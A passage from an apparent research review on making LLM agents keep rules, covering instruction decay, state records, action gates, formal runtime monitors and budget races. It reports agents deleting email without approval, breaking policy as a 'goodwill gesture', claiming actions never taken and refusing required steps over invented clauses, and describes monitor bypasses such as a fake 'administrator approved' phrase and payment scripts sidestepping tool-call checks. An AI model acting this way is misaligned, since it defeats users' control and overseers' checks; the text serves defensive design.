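| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
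| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points, and a smaller share from the ban on code blocks. The bullet-point rule was also worded partly as a requirement to use only numbered lists. A model writing a long technical report is more likely to use bullet points than the word "however", so the strength of the model's habits may matter more than whether a rule forbids or requires something.

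Results from the other models make a general law even less likely. The study covers 12 models and 4,416 trials but recorded each rule separately for only four models. Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points as the conversation went on, but it included the required audit marker in fewer than half of its reports even at turn 5. Nemotron got better at its duties over time. Gemma 4 followed nearly every rule at every length.

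Gamage mainly attributes the decline to the dilution of attention as the context grows. But duties may last longer than prohibitions because the model's earlier replies serve as examples. Each reply that begins with the status label gives the model something to copy, whereas avoiding bullet points does not. Violations can spread the same way, since a bulleted list from turn 10 is still in the context on turn 16. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that models keeping running sums made more mistakes when the context contained their own earlier mistakes.

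Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these explanations, but Mistral's results make an explanation based on length alone less convincing. In a second version of the test, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra tools, about 10,000 tokens. From turn 10 onwards, Mistral followed the bullet-point rule at least as often with this extra text as without it. A better test would give the model an equally long history in which all its earlier replies had followed the rules.

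The GHOST scenarios also suggest that copying from earlier replies matters. The rule to back up a file before deleting it requires an action rather than forbidding one, yet agents often neglected it after a long conversation. The agent doesn't make a backup in every reply, as it does with a status label, so the history contains no examples to copy. If this is right, the office assistant could keep sending a tidy report every evening long after it has stopped asking before it deletes things.

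### Promises the agent makes itself

An agent's own statements also commit it to things. Interactive fiction can test whether it keeps to them, because a narrator who says a door is locked can't later let someone walk through it without an explanation. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan et al., 2026) introduces NCP-Bench, a benchmark built from the plots of 100 films. One model narrates the story and another plays a character who tries to skip or undo parts of the plot. The narrator has to keep to the facts established so far and to commitments about the plot, for example that a betrayal comes only after an alliance. After each turn, a third model checks for contradictions, and the story ends at the first one it confirms.

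GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42% of its stories were still free of conflicts after 20 turns, which would mean about a 4% chance of a conflict per turn if the risk were constant. Depending on the narrator, contradictions of established facts ended 40% to 68% of stories, and broken plot commitments ended 24% to 54%. Some stories contained both.

GPT-5.2 lasted longest as a narrator, at 33 turns on average, but got through only 10% of the plot, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 lasted 16 turns and got through 15%. A narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen, just as an agent can stay within budget by doing nothing.

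Some of the failures came from the narrator giving in to the player. When a cooperative player replaced the difficult one, the share of stories in which GPT-4o-mini broke a plot commitment fell from 26% to 9%, but the share with factual contradictions only fell from 60% to 56%. Adding a memory system lowered broken commitments to 4% but left contradictions at 59%. It also made the narrator ignore the player's actions more often. Ma and colleagues suspect this was because the system's summaries left out the details of those actions.

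An agent can also make a promise it has no way to keep. If a customer asks the office assistant for a reminder tomorrow morning, it may agree even though it runs only when someone sends it a message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. Whether a promise is empty depends only on the agent's tools and on when it runs, so an operator can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

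Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of replies. Most of these replies contained an empty promise, and the rest claimed that the agent had already done something it hadn't, such as setting a reminder. The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol usually explained that it couldn't do what the user asked, and it failed in only 4.4% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, and was stricter than human reviewers. After allowing for its false alarms, Tang and colleagues estimate that the smaller models failed in at least 31.5% of replies.

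Giving the models a scheduling tool lowered their failure rate to 14.8%, but they didn't always use it. Leaving out replies that first asked the user for details, they made 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call without making the call. The researchers then compared three remedies:

| Remedy | Change in failures, no tools | Change in failures, with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals, with a scheduler |
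|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can do later | −20.9 points | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also instruct it to call the tool or admit that it can't help | −40.6 points | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 points | −12.5 | +0.8 |

None of these remedies reliably made the models call the scheduler. Rewriting a reply removes the false promise, but the customer still doesn't get a reminder.

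After deleting Yue's emails, OpenClaw told her that it had saved a rule in its memory to show a plan and get her approval before acting. It also promised, "It won't happen again." Saving the rule is the right kind of tool call for such a promise, but Tang and colleagues' test checks only that the agent made a call, not that it will later read and obey what it saved. Compaction can also delete a saved rule from the conversation after the harness loads it, as Chen found for rules in memory entries.

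## Is it enough to show an agent its correct state?

If an agent loses count or overlooks an approval, an obvious remedy is to have ordinary software keep the record and show it to the model at every step. The agent then only has to apply the record and comply with the result. Zhang and colleagues, whose agent booked a finished step a second time, measured how often this is enough. They gave models the same projects and varied whether the agent read the record, received an instruction based on it, or faced a gate that refused actions contradicting it.

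### Steps, receipts and traps

Each test is a simulated procurement project that runs over 44 messages. The opening brief lists the steps and their prerequisites, and says that the agent should perform each step once unless the user explicitly orders a redo. The user then asks for steps out of order and changes the plan partway through. A state machine gives every step one of four statuses:

| Status | When it applies | Correct response to a request |
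|---|---|---|
| To do | All prerequisites are done | Carry out the step once |
| Blocked | A prerequisite isn't done | Say what is missing |
| Done | A valid receipt exists | Confirm it, and repeat the step only if the user orders a redo |
| Cancelled | The user has dropped the step | Decline |

Only a receipt can move a step to "done". It combines the step's code from the brief with the new work-order number that comes with each request, so an agent can't complete a step just by claiming to have done it. Software scores the receipts by exact matching, and a project succeeds only if the agent makes no mistakes in it. Each project includes two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, a question about the cancelled step and one genuine order to redo something.

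The researchers compared four conditions:

- **Transcript:** the agent sees only the brief and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** software adds the exact status of every step to each user message.
- **Instruction:** a separate call to the model, the matcher, works out which step the user means. Software looks up that step's status and adds one line telling the agent what to do.
- **Gate:** the agent gets the same instruction, and software also refuses any booking that contradicts the state.

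The checklist had an advantage because its state was always correct, while the instruction and the gate used a state machine that the model had extracted from the brief, which could contain mistakes.

### One request, four replies

The double booking occurs in the paper's worked example. The agent has already obtained an insurance certificate under work order W1941 when the user mentions the delivery insurance again. It books the step a second time both with only the transcript and with the checklist. With the instruction, it replies that it completed the step under W1941 and that nothing more is needed. In the gate condition, it cites the old receipt, so the gate has nothing to block.

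To find out why agents repeat steps, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such requests from the transcript condition and put them to Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion parameters, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Share of replies that repeat the step |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10% |
| Checklist added to the system message | 21% |
| Instruction not to redo the step, in the user's message | 1% |
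| The same instruction in the system message | 9% |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as prose | 36% |
| Agent's earlier reply erased | 79% |

When the model gave one answer to each unchanged request, it repeated the step 52 times, and 42 of those replies never mentioned that the step was already done. In those 42, the model checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead without checking whether the step still needed doing. It failed to apply the state it was shown, and an instruction prevents this by giving the model the conclusion.

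The position of the text also matters. Chen found that putting a standing rule in the system message protects it from compaction. However, information about the current request worked much better next to that request.

### How much each condition helped

The table shows the share of ten-step projects completed without a mistake, with 128 projects per figure:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning each turn | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
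|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Instruction | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Gate | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the checklist and no reasoning, the larger model handled 95.6% of the scored turns correctly but completed only 55% of the projects, because each project has about 16 such turns.

The strict scoring makes the checklist look worse than it is. It sometimes counted a refusal as a booking because the agent had quoted a receipt code in it. When the researchers stopped counting these cases, the larger model's scores without reasoning became 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. Showing the state then accounts for most of the improvement, though about one project in five still fails with the state shown.

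The score with the gate is a poor measure of the model. A script that tried to book every request without reading anything would score 0.99 behind the same gate, because the gate blocks wrong bookings.

Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps so much that no condition in the ten-step projects was reliably better than the one before it. In fifteen-step projects, the scores with reasoning were 0.63, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93, so the checklist still helped. But when the brief omitted the rule about performing each step once, the larger model completed only 29% of ten-step projects from the transcript, even with reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, completed 16 of 32 projects without that rule and all 32 with it. A strong model that reasons may need no external record for a task like this, although at 95% confidence, 32 successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 9%.

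In several runs, reasoning also led the agent to refuse a step that the software had told it to perform. Nine of these refusals cited a "project terminated" clause that didn't exist. A gate can't fix these refusals because it blocks wrong actions and has no way to make the agent take the right one.

### A ledger the agent writes itself

The agent did better with a ledger it kept itself than with the exact checklist. It had instructions to record in its replies which steps were done, cancelled or still to do. Software showed it those entries every turn, but nothing checked them. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B completed 70% of ten-step projects with the ledger and 55% with the checklist. For fifteen-step projects, the figures were 79% and 59%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down a state constrains a model's behaviour more strongly than reading one.

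Their own data give this explanation little support. If it were right, agents with their own ledger should have repeated fewer finished steps than agents with the checklist. They repeated 27 steps compared with 25 in the ten-step projects, and 21 compared with 19 in the fifteen-step ones. In 44 of the 46 cases where an agent repeated the step that the user had just mentioned, its ledger already marked that step as done.

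Most of the difference comes from the scoring, which counted an agent as booking a cancelled step when it had only quoted a code in a refusal. This accounts for 35 of the 36 such bookings recorded for agents with the checklist in one set of projects and 26 of the 27 in the other. Under the more lenient scoring, the ledger's lead is smaller, at 81% to 79% in the ten-step projects and 80% to 77% in the fifteen-step ones.

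There is better evidence that a model relies on the original record of its own actions. Erasing the agent's earlier reply made it repeat the step in 79% of cases. Adding exact copies of relevant past exchanges to the transcript raised success on ten-step projects from 38% to 67%. Adding paraphrased memories from Mem0, a memory tool, raised it only to 43%, an increase that could be due to chance. These paraphrases often named the finished step and its receipt number, but the agent repeated the step anyway.

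An agent's own notes can also lead it to act unsafely. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had agents write notes after interactions in which, for example, a user objected to being asked for confirmation. In 57 of 58 comparisons, agents later took more unsafe actions with their notes than with the raw transcript. But notes also differ from transcripts in length and generality, so this doesn't show that it matters who wrote the notes. A direct test would give an agent a ledger that another run had written in the same format.

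### When the software gets it wrong

The instruction and the gate both depend on the matcher, and the users' requests in the main experiment closely followed a few templates. When another model reworded the requests, the matcher still picked the right step almost 98% of the time, but success fell from 92% to 58% with instructions and from 100% to 78% with the gate. Success in the transcript and checklist conditions didn't change reliably. In most of its errors, the matcher confused "the major equipment acquisition" with a different equipment step. The software could then tell the agent that unfinished work was already done, and the agent acted accordingly.

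Mistakes in the state were just as harmful. When the researchers corrupted the gate's state less than once per project on average, success fell from 98% to 72%.

Users may also miss a refusal. When the smaller model's bookings were refused, 70 of its 86 replies read as though it had done the work, because it received the refusal only on the next turn. Reporting the refusal before the agent finished its reply reduced this to 0 of 89.

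### Can blocking actions raise success?

A gate can make an agent more useful as well as safer. In the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the agent has a written policy, but the booking tools carry out changes without checking whether the policy allows them. The benchmark grades the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation fails the task. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still succeed.

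*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested four gates on the 50 airline tasks. Each gate is a short program that compares the proposed action with the database and allows it or returns a reason for refusing. The gates check whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, whether a baggage change follows the rules, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read a record before changing it.

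With five attempts per task, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the model solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals and produced most of the gain, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test. They note that the gain may come partly from the explanation given with each refusal.

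Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment that helps to separate the two effects. Qwen3-235B attempted the same 50 tasks twice in each condition:

| Condition | Success | Forbidden changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| No added check | 39% | 26 |
| Policy-relevant state shown | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent can override | 49% | 8 |
| Refusal | 54% | 0 |

The last three conditions are too close to rank by success, so information alone may explain much of the gain. They differ more clearly in violations. In one run, the agent was warned that a booking didn't qualify for cancellation, but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture" after the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation. The agent already had the relevant information, so only a refusal by the system could have prevented the violation.

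The same gate made no reliable difference to Qwen3.6-35B, whose success rate went from 73.0% to 75.5%. Without the gate, only 7 of its 200 runs contained a violation that the gate could have caught, compared with 24 of 100 for Qwen3-235B. The smaller model mostly got details wrong in permitted actions, such as the wrong flight.

A higher score also doesn't always mean the agent did more useful work. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the right outcome is to change nothing, so an agent that never touched a booking could pass up to 48%. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to turn the written policy into gate rules. These raised Llama-3.3-70B's success from 22.8% to 46.8%, but its changes to the database fell from 1.65 to 0.11 per run, so most of the gain probably came from making fewer changes. Gemma 4, a smaller model, went from 39.2% to 47.6%. That difference could be chance,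 though the model became reliably better at solving the same task two, three or four times in a row.

Neither study found a gain on the benchmark's retail tasks. Reddy and colleagues attribute their result to the retail tools, which already block many forbidden actions.

Automatically written rules also need checking. When Yu and colleagues switched off their checks, 8 of 14 airline rules could never work properly. One retail rule blocked all actions until the customer was logged in, including the lookups needed to log the customer in.

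Gates can also lower success, especially if they rely on a weak model's judgement. Ray tested language models as gates. With a 3-billion-parameter gate, an agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter gate, it fell to 24.3%, a drop small enough to be chance.

Combining a display with a gate gives mixed results. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) showed agents a ledger of the records they had looked up and checked proposed changes against it. Three open models improved on airline and retail tasks, but all three did worse on single attempts at telecom tasks. Kimi K2.5, for example, fell from 90.8% to 76.5%. Across all the tasks, 70% of the remaining failures were required actions that the agent never took.

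### Recognising when to act

Some commitments depend on noticing when to act. The office assistant might promise to send an invoice once a customer is happy with the repair, and the customer might write only that "everything runs smoothly now". The record can show that the invoice is waiting, but someone still has to judge whether that message means it is time to send it.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether an agent notices when postponed tasks become due while it carries on with everyday activities in a simulated week. Liu and Gabriel compared eight models in eight configurations and found no strategy that was best for every model. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models could recall information almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens when asked, but became much worse at acting on it unprompted.

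Zhang and colleagues ran their conditions on one week from the Liu and Gabriel benchmark. The score, called F1, combines the share of due tasks that the agent performed with the share of its actions that were due:

| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Self-written ledger | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Instruction | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate refuses tasks that the matcher hasn't judged due | 0.70 | 0.55 |
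| Gate refuses only finished or cancelled tasks | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the record worked best for the larger model and tied for best for the smaller one. It also beat the self-written ledger, which is further evidence that writing a state does not generally work better than reading one. Each figure averages four runs of the same week, so small differences mean little.

The stricter gate did badly with the smaller model because its matcher recognised only 37% of the due tasks. It refused about 21 actions per run, about 17 of which were correct. Instructions made the larger model check the clock and other hidden information more often, so it missed fewer tasks, but it also followed the matcher's false alarms.

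The displayed record stopped most of the larger model's false alarms but didn't prompt the model to look for information it couldn't see. The model still missed all 15 tasks that depended on a hidden condition it had to query.

### Choosing between display, instruction and refusal

Refusal works best when software can decide from reliable records whether an action is allowed, and when the agent would otherwise break the rule often enough, or with serious enough consequences, to justify an occasional wrong refusal. The assistant's spending cap looks like a good case. The gate can read the amount from the payment request and the total from the ledger, so it doesn't need a matcher to interpret wording. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test budgets, and the studies of displayed budgets didn't compare displays with refusals.

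An instruction is more useful than a gate when the agent might not act, or might not draw the right conclusion from the record. The software can use an instruction to tell the assistant that a customer's approved refund is ready to send, which it can't do with a gate. But the software has to identify the right request, because an agent that follows instructions will also follow a wrong one. The instruction should name the item it refers to, so that the agent or the user can spot a mismatch.

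Showing the agent its state works well for decisions that depend on reading free text, such as whether a customer's reply counts as a request to stop reminders. The model can consider the message and the record together, without relying on a matcher that could be wrong. Showing the state may also be enough for a strong model that reasons before acting and has clear rules, if the firm can tolerate an occasional violation.

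## What can an external monitor guarantee?

In the airline tests, refusal was the only condition in which no forbidden change went through. But 100 runs without a violation don't rule out one in the next thousand. For some rules, it is possible to prove that a monitor will prevent every violation, whatever the model does. Whether such a proof exists depends on how an agent can break the rule.

### Rules that fail at a definite moment

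A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows up in a finite history. Let $P$ be the set of complete runs that the rule permits, including runs that never end. The rule is a safety property if, for every run $x$ outside $P$,

$$\exists n\ \forall y:\quad x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of $x$ and $y$ is any continuation. A spending cap qualifies, because the payment that takes the day's total past $500 breaks it for good. The rule "every payment eventually gets a confirmation" doesn't. However long a payment has waited, the confirmation could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite history proves a violation.

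Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that can only watch a program's actions and stop the program can enforce only safety properties. Basin (2012) summarises the result as two conditions: the sequence of actions must be enough to decide whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen in any opening part of a compliant run.

A monitor can't enforce the confirmation rule because it can refuse an action but can't make the agent act. If the assistant pays a supplier and never asks for a confirmation, the monitor has nothing to refuse. Adding a deadline doesn't fully solve this. "A confirmation by 5 p.m." is a safety property because it is violated at a definite moment, but the monitor can't stop time from passing. Later theorists therefore distinguish actions that a monitor can block from events that it can only observe.

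*Edit automata*, a 2005 article by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, analyses monitors that can suppress a single action or insert a new one, as well as stop a program. Such a monitor can enforce the confirmation rule by holding each payment until its confirmation arrives. This works only if the payment can wait. If a supplier confirms an order only after receiving the money, both sides will wait forever.

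*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. Its monitor can release an action, refuse it, or hold it while the agent continues working on a private copy of the files. A language model or a person later decides what to do with held actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. A stricter version, which refused every action its written policy couldn't clear, was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding actions instead of refusing them therefore mainly helped the agent complete ordinary tasks. Some attacks still succeeded, so the choice of which actions to release isn't guaranteed to be right.

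### What the monitor has to remember

Ray studies monitors for agents whose actions are irreversible, and requires that a monitor never let a run break the rule and never alter a run that would have kept it. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any spending cap by refusing every payment.

Ray's main theorem is that a monitor can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the monitor has enough memory to recognise the histories that haven't yet broken it. If both conditions hold, the monitor can track the history and refuse any action that would complete a bad prefix. If the rule isn't a safety property, some run breaks it without ever containing a bad prefix. The agent could still go on to comply after each step of that run, so the second requirement forces the monitor to allow every step, and the whole forbidden run gets through. Making random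 decisions or replacing a refused action with a different one doesn't help.

The memory in Ray's model consists of a fixed number of states, a few stored values, and counters that the monitor looks up by key. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient needs one counter for each combination of recipient and day. When the agent proposes to send an amount $v$ to recipient $k$ on day $w$, the monitor allows it if

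$$\mathrm{spent}_{k,w} + v \le c,$$

where $c$ is the cap, and then adds $v$ to the counter. The number of recipients can grow without limit, but each check uses a single counter. The office assistant's reminder limit works the same way with one counter per customer. Even the duty roster needs only its 120 states.

Running a rule is easier than analysing it in advance. A firm might want to check whether its rules can ever block anything, since a rule with a mistake may never apply. Ray proves that no program can check this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so a program that could check this would also determine whether any given program ever stops, which no general method can do.

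The question can be answered if counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and the rules for one key don't depend on another key's counter. The analysis may take a long time, but the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Transfer caps, revocation and authentication before access all fit these restrictions. A cap that credits refunds does not, because its counter can go down. The monitor can still enforce such a cap, but Ray's result no longer guarantees that a tool can analyse it.

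### When the monitor has to guess

The theorem also assumes that the monitor can correctly identify each action. That is easy for a payment, but Ray's rule against emailing personal data to outsiders requires a judgment about each email, and any classifier or language model making that judgment will sometimes be wrong. The monitor's designer then has to balance missed violations against blocked legitimate emails.

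To keep the chance of any leak below 5% over 50 emails that contain personal data, Ray's method requires a miss rate of at most 0.1% per email. Ray tested looser targets on a different task, telling attackers' goals from users' requests in 132 short texts. With a target miss rate of 5%, calibration made all 23 judges block everything. With a target of 10%, Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. This overblocking is partly due to the small number of examples, because the method has to be conservative when it has little data.

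*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes a method that keeps uncertain judgements as probabilities rather than turning each into a yes or no too early. In one example, an agent tries to send an outside service text that depends on two earlier messages. A classifier gives a 45% chance that the first message is confidential and a 25% chance that the second is. A monitor that judges each message separately against a 50% threshold clears both. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they aren't.

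Their monitor computes an upper bound on the overall risk that holds however the errors are correlated, and blocks the action if the bound is too high. The bound is guaranteed only if the classifier's probabilities are right and attackers cannot influence its errors. Ray's tests suggest that the second condition can fail. For 8 of 11 judges, adding a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request raised the share of missed attacks by 20 to 60 percentage points.

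### Checking one payment

The cap needs no such judgement. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the usual procedure for a monitor as intercepting an action, evaluating it and then committing it. If the office assistant has spent $470 today, the procedure works as follows:

1. The assistant requests a $40 payment, and the monitor intercepts the request before it reaches the bank.
2. The monitor takes the date from its own clock and looks up the day's total in the ledger, which is $470.
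3. It calculates the total after the payment, which would be $510.
4. Since $510 is above $500, it refuses the payment, leaves the ledger at $470 and tells the assistant why.
5. The assistant then requests a $28 payment. The total would be $498, so the monitor sends the payment and records the new total.

The total starts each day at zero, and it changes only when the new value is at most $500. If the monitor handles one request at a time, the total can therefore never exceed the cap. The proof doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it still holds if compaction has deleted the cap from the assistant's context.

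### Two sub-agents and one budget

An agent can start sub-agents, which work on parts of a task at the same time. Suppose the firm has spent $300 today, and two sub-agents each want to place a $150 order:

| Step | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the budget: $200 left | | $300 |
| 2 | | Checks the budget: $200 left | $300 |
| 3 | Pays $150 | | $450 |
| 4 | | Pays $150 | $600 |

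Both checks were correct when they ran, but the total is $100 over the cap. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on the order in which the steps run.

To prevent it, the monitor has to check the budget and claim the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. This is an atomic reservation. Let $S$ be the spending that the bank has confirmed, $R$ the total of all open reservations, and $c$ the most that the new action could cost. The monitor admits the action only if

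$$S + R + c \le B,$$

where $B$ is the cap, and it adds $c$ to $R$ in the same step. When the bank reports the actual charge $a$, the monitor removes $c$ from $R$ and adds $a$ to $S$. As long as $a \le c$, this can't increase $S + R$. Only a new reservation can, and the check stops it from going past $B$. In the example, the first sub-agent's reservation brings $S + R$ to $450. The second would bring it to $600, so the monitor refuses.

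*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, makes the same distinction between a preliminary check and a reservation, with only the reservation holding money. If a payment request times out, the monitor may be unable to determine whether the money left the account. *Agent libOS* releases the reservation only when it is certain that the action never started. Otherwise, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. This can leave some of the budget unused, but it prevents other agents from spending money that may already be gone.

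Another solution is to split the budget when the agent delegates work. The assistant could give each sub-agent $100 of the remaining $200. Each sub-agent can then check its own allowance without consulting the other. But neither can now place its $150 order, although the firm could afford one of them.

Splitting a budget between agents works only if the parent loses exactly what the child gains. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that splits budgets this way. It reports that an early version mistakenly accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $200 could give a child −$100 and end up with $300. *Agent libOS* charges each action to the sub-agent and to every agent above it, so a long chain of delegation can't exceed the original limit.

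The same race can occur between sessions. If the assistant runs in two chat windows and each keeps its own total, the firm's $500 daily cap applies to each window separately. Both sessions have to reserve money from one shared ledger, and that ledger has to survive a restart.

### Overspending in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents in which agents overspent, drawn from the public issue trackers of 21 projects between 2023 and 2026. The money generally went on model calls, not on purchases by the agent. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a compaction loop.

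The catalogue has another 47 entries, and in most of them maintainers acknowledge that their software lacked a working budget limit or users ask for one. Khan attributes 27 of the 110 entries to retry loops, 22 to costs that users couldn't properly see, and 11 to work that an agent delegated to several other agents. These groups are rough, since two reviewers often disagreed about where an entry belonged. Khan looked specifically for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

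A cap on total spending would limit the damage in all these cases, but only if the software checks it before each call. Khan ran a retry loop with a two-cent cap in five existing set-ups, and all five exceeded it in all 30 of their runs. Three limited the number of steps or turns, which doesn't limit the cost. The other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Khan's own tool, which reserves the maximum cost before each call, stayed within the cap in all 30 runs.

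A separate test recreated the delegation race. Three sub-agents ran at the same time, and each made one call to Claude Haiku 4.5. Every version of the program had 30 runs, and the amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent:

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock, Python | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock, Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
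| Shared counter with a lock, Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget, Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock makes the check and the reservation a single step. The locked Rust version spent so little because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt. The runs of each version were nearly identical, so the 30 out of 30 result shows how the race works, but not how often it would occur in real use. The version without a lock also stayed within budget when the budget was large enough for all three calls. A firm could therefore test a faulty ledger with a large budget, find no problem, and overspend later with a smaller one.

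Khan's split budget relies on Rust, a programming language whose compiler can ensure that a program uses a value at most once. Handing a budget to a sub-agent uses it up, so the compiler rejects any program that tries to spend it again. It rejected all three attempts to write the race in Rust with this kind of budget. But properly locked counters prevented overspending just as well, and so did a four-line Python counter when there was only one agent. The typed design mainly protects against programmers forgetting the lock. Most of the projects in the catalogue use Python, which doesn't offer this protection.

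### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules that depend on an agent's history don't need a counter. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of actions. For example, a shop's customer service agent may open an order only after it has identified the customer, and only if that customer placed the order.

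When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, to check whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy every rule. If no continuation could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the call, but commercial models have to generate the whole response again. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has followed the rules so far, it will still comply after any call that Agent-C allows.

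Agent-C also accepts rules about the future, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens, but it can't enforce them in the same way. It allows the agent to open a file because the agent could still close it later. If the agent tries to finish without closing the file, Agent-C ends the run with an error. The proof for complete runs covers only those that end normally.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with models from 2025. With Agent-C, every run kept the rules. The table shows how often agents kept them without it, and how many tasks they completed without breaking a rule:

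| Tasks and model | Kept the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, no monitor | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

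Agent-C's perfect compliance follows largely from its design, so the completion rates are more informative. They rose in every row, and rose most for the weakest model. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, which counts a task as failed if the agent reached the right result but broke a rule along the way.

The researchers also wrote 17 tasks for each setting in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as a refund to a different payment method. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did what the customer wanted in 29% of the retail tasks, although its instructions contained the rules. With Agent-C, this never happened. However, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

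Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment on τ-bench in which the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The paper cautions that this finding comes from a single study.

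### What the guarantee depends on

A monitor controls only the actions that pass through it. If the office assistant can run code and has the firm's banking password, it could write a script that pays a supplier directly, and a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss the payment. Hempel and colleagues therefore put their monitor at the edge of the virtual machine the agent runs in. Scripts and tool calls must both cross that edge as file or network operations, and checking each operation takes about 2 milliseconds. For payments, it is simpler to give the password only to the monitor.

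People can bypass the ledger too. Kamath and colleagues assume that nothing else changes the data their monitor relies on while the agent is running. If the firm's owner pays a supplier from a phone, that payment has to reach the ledger before the monitor approves the next one. Otherwise, the two payments together could exceed the cap.

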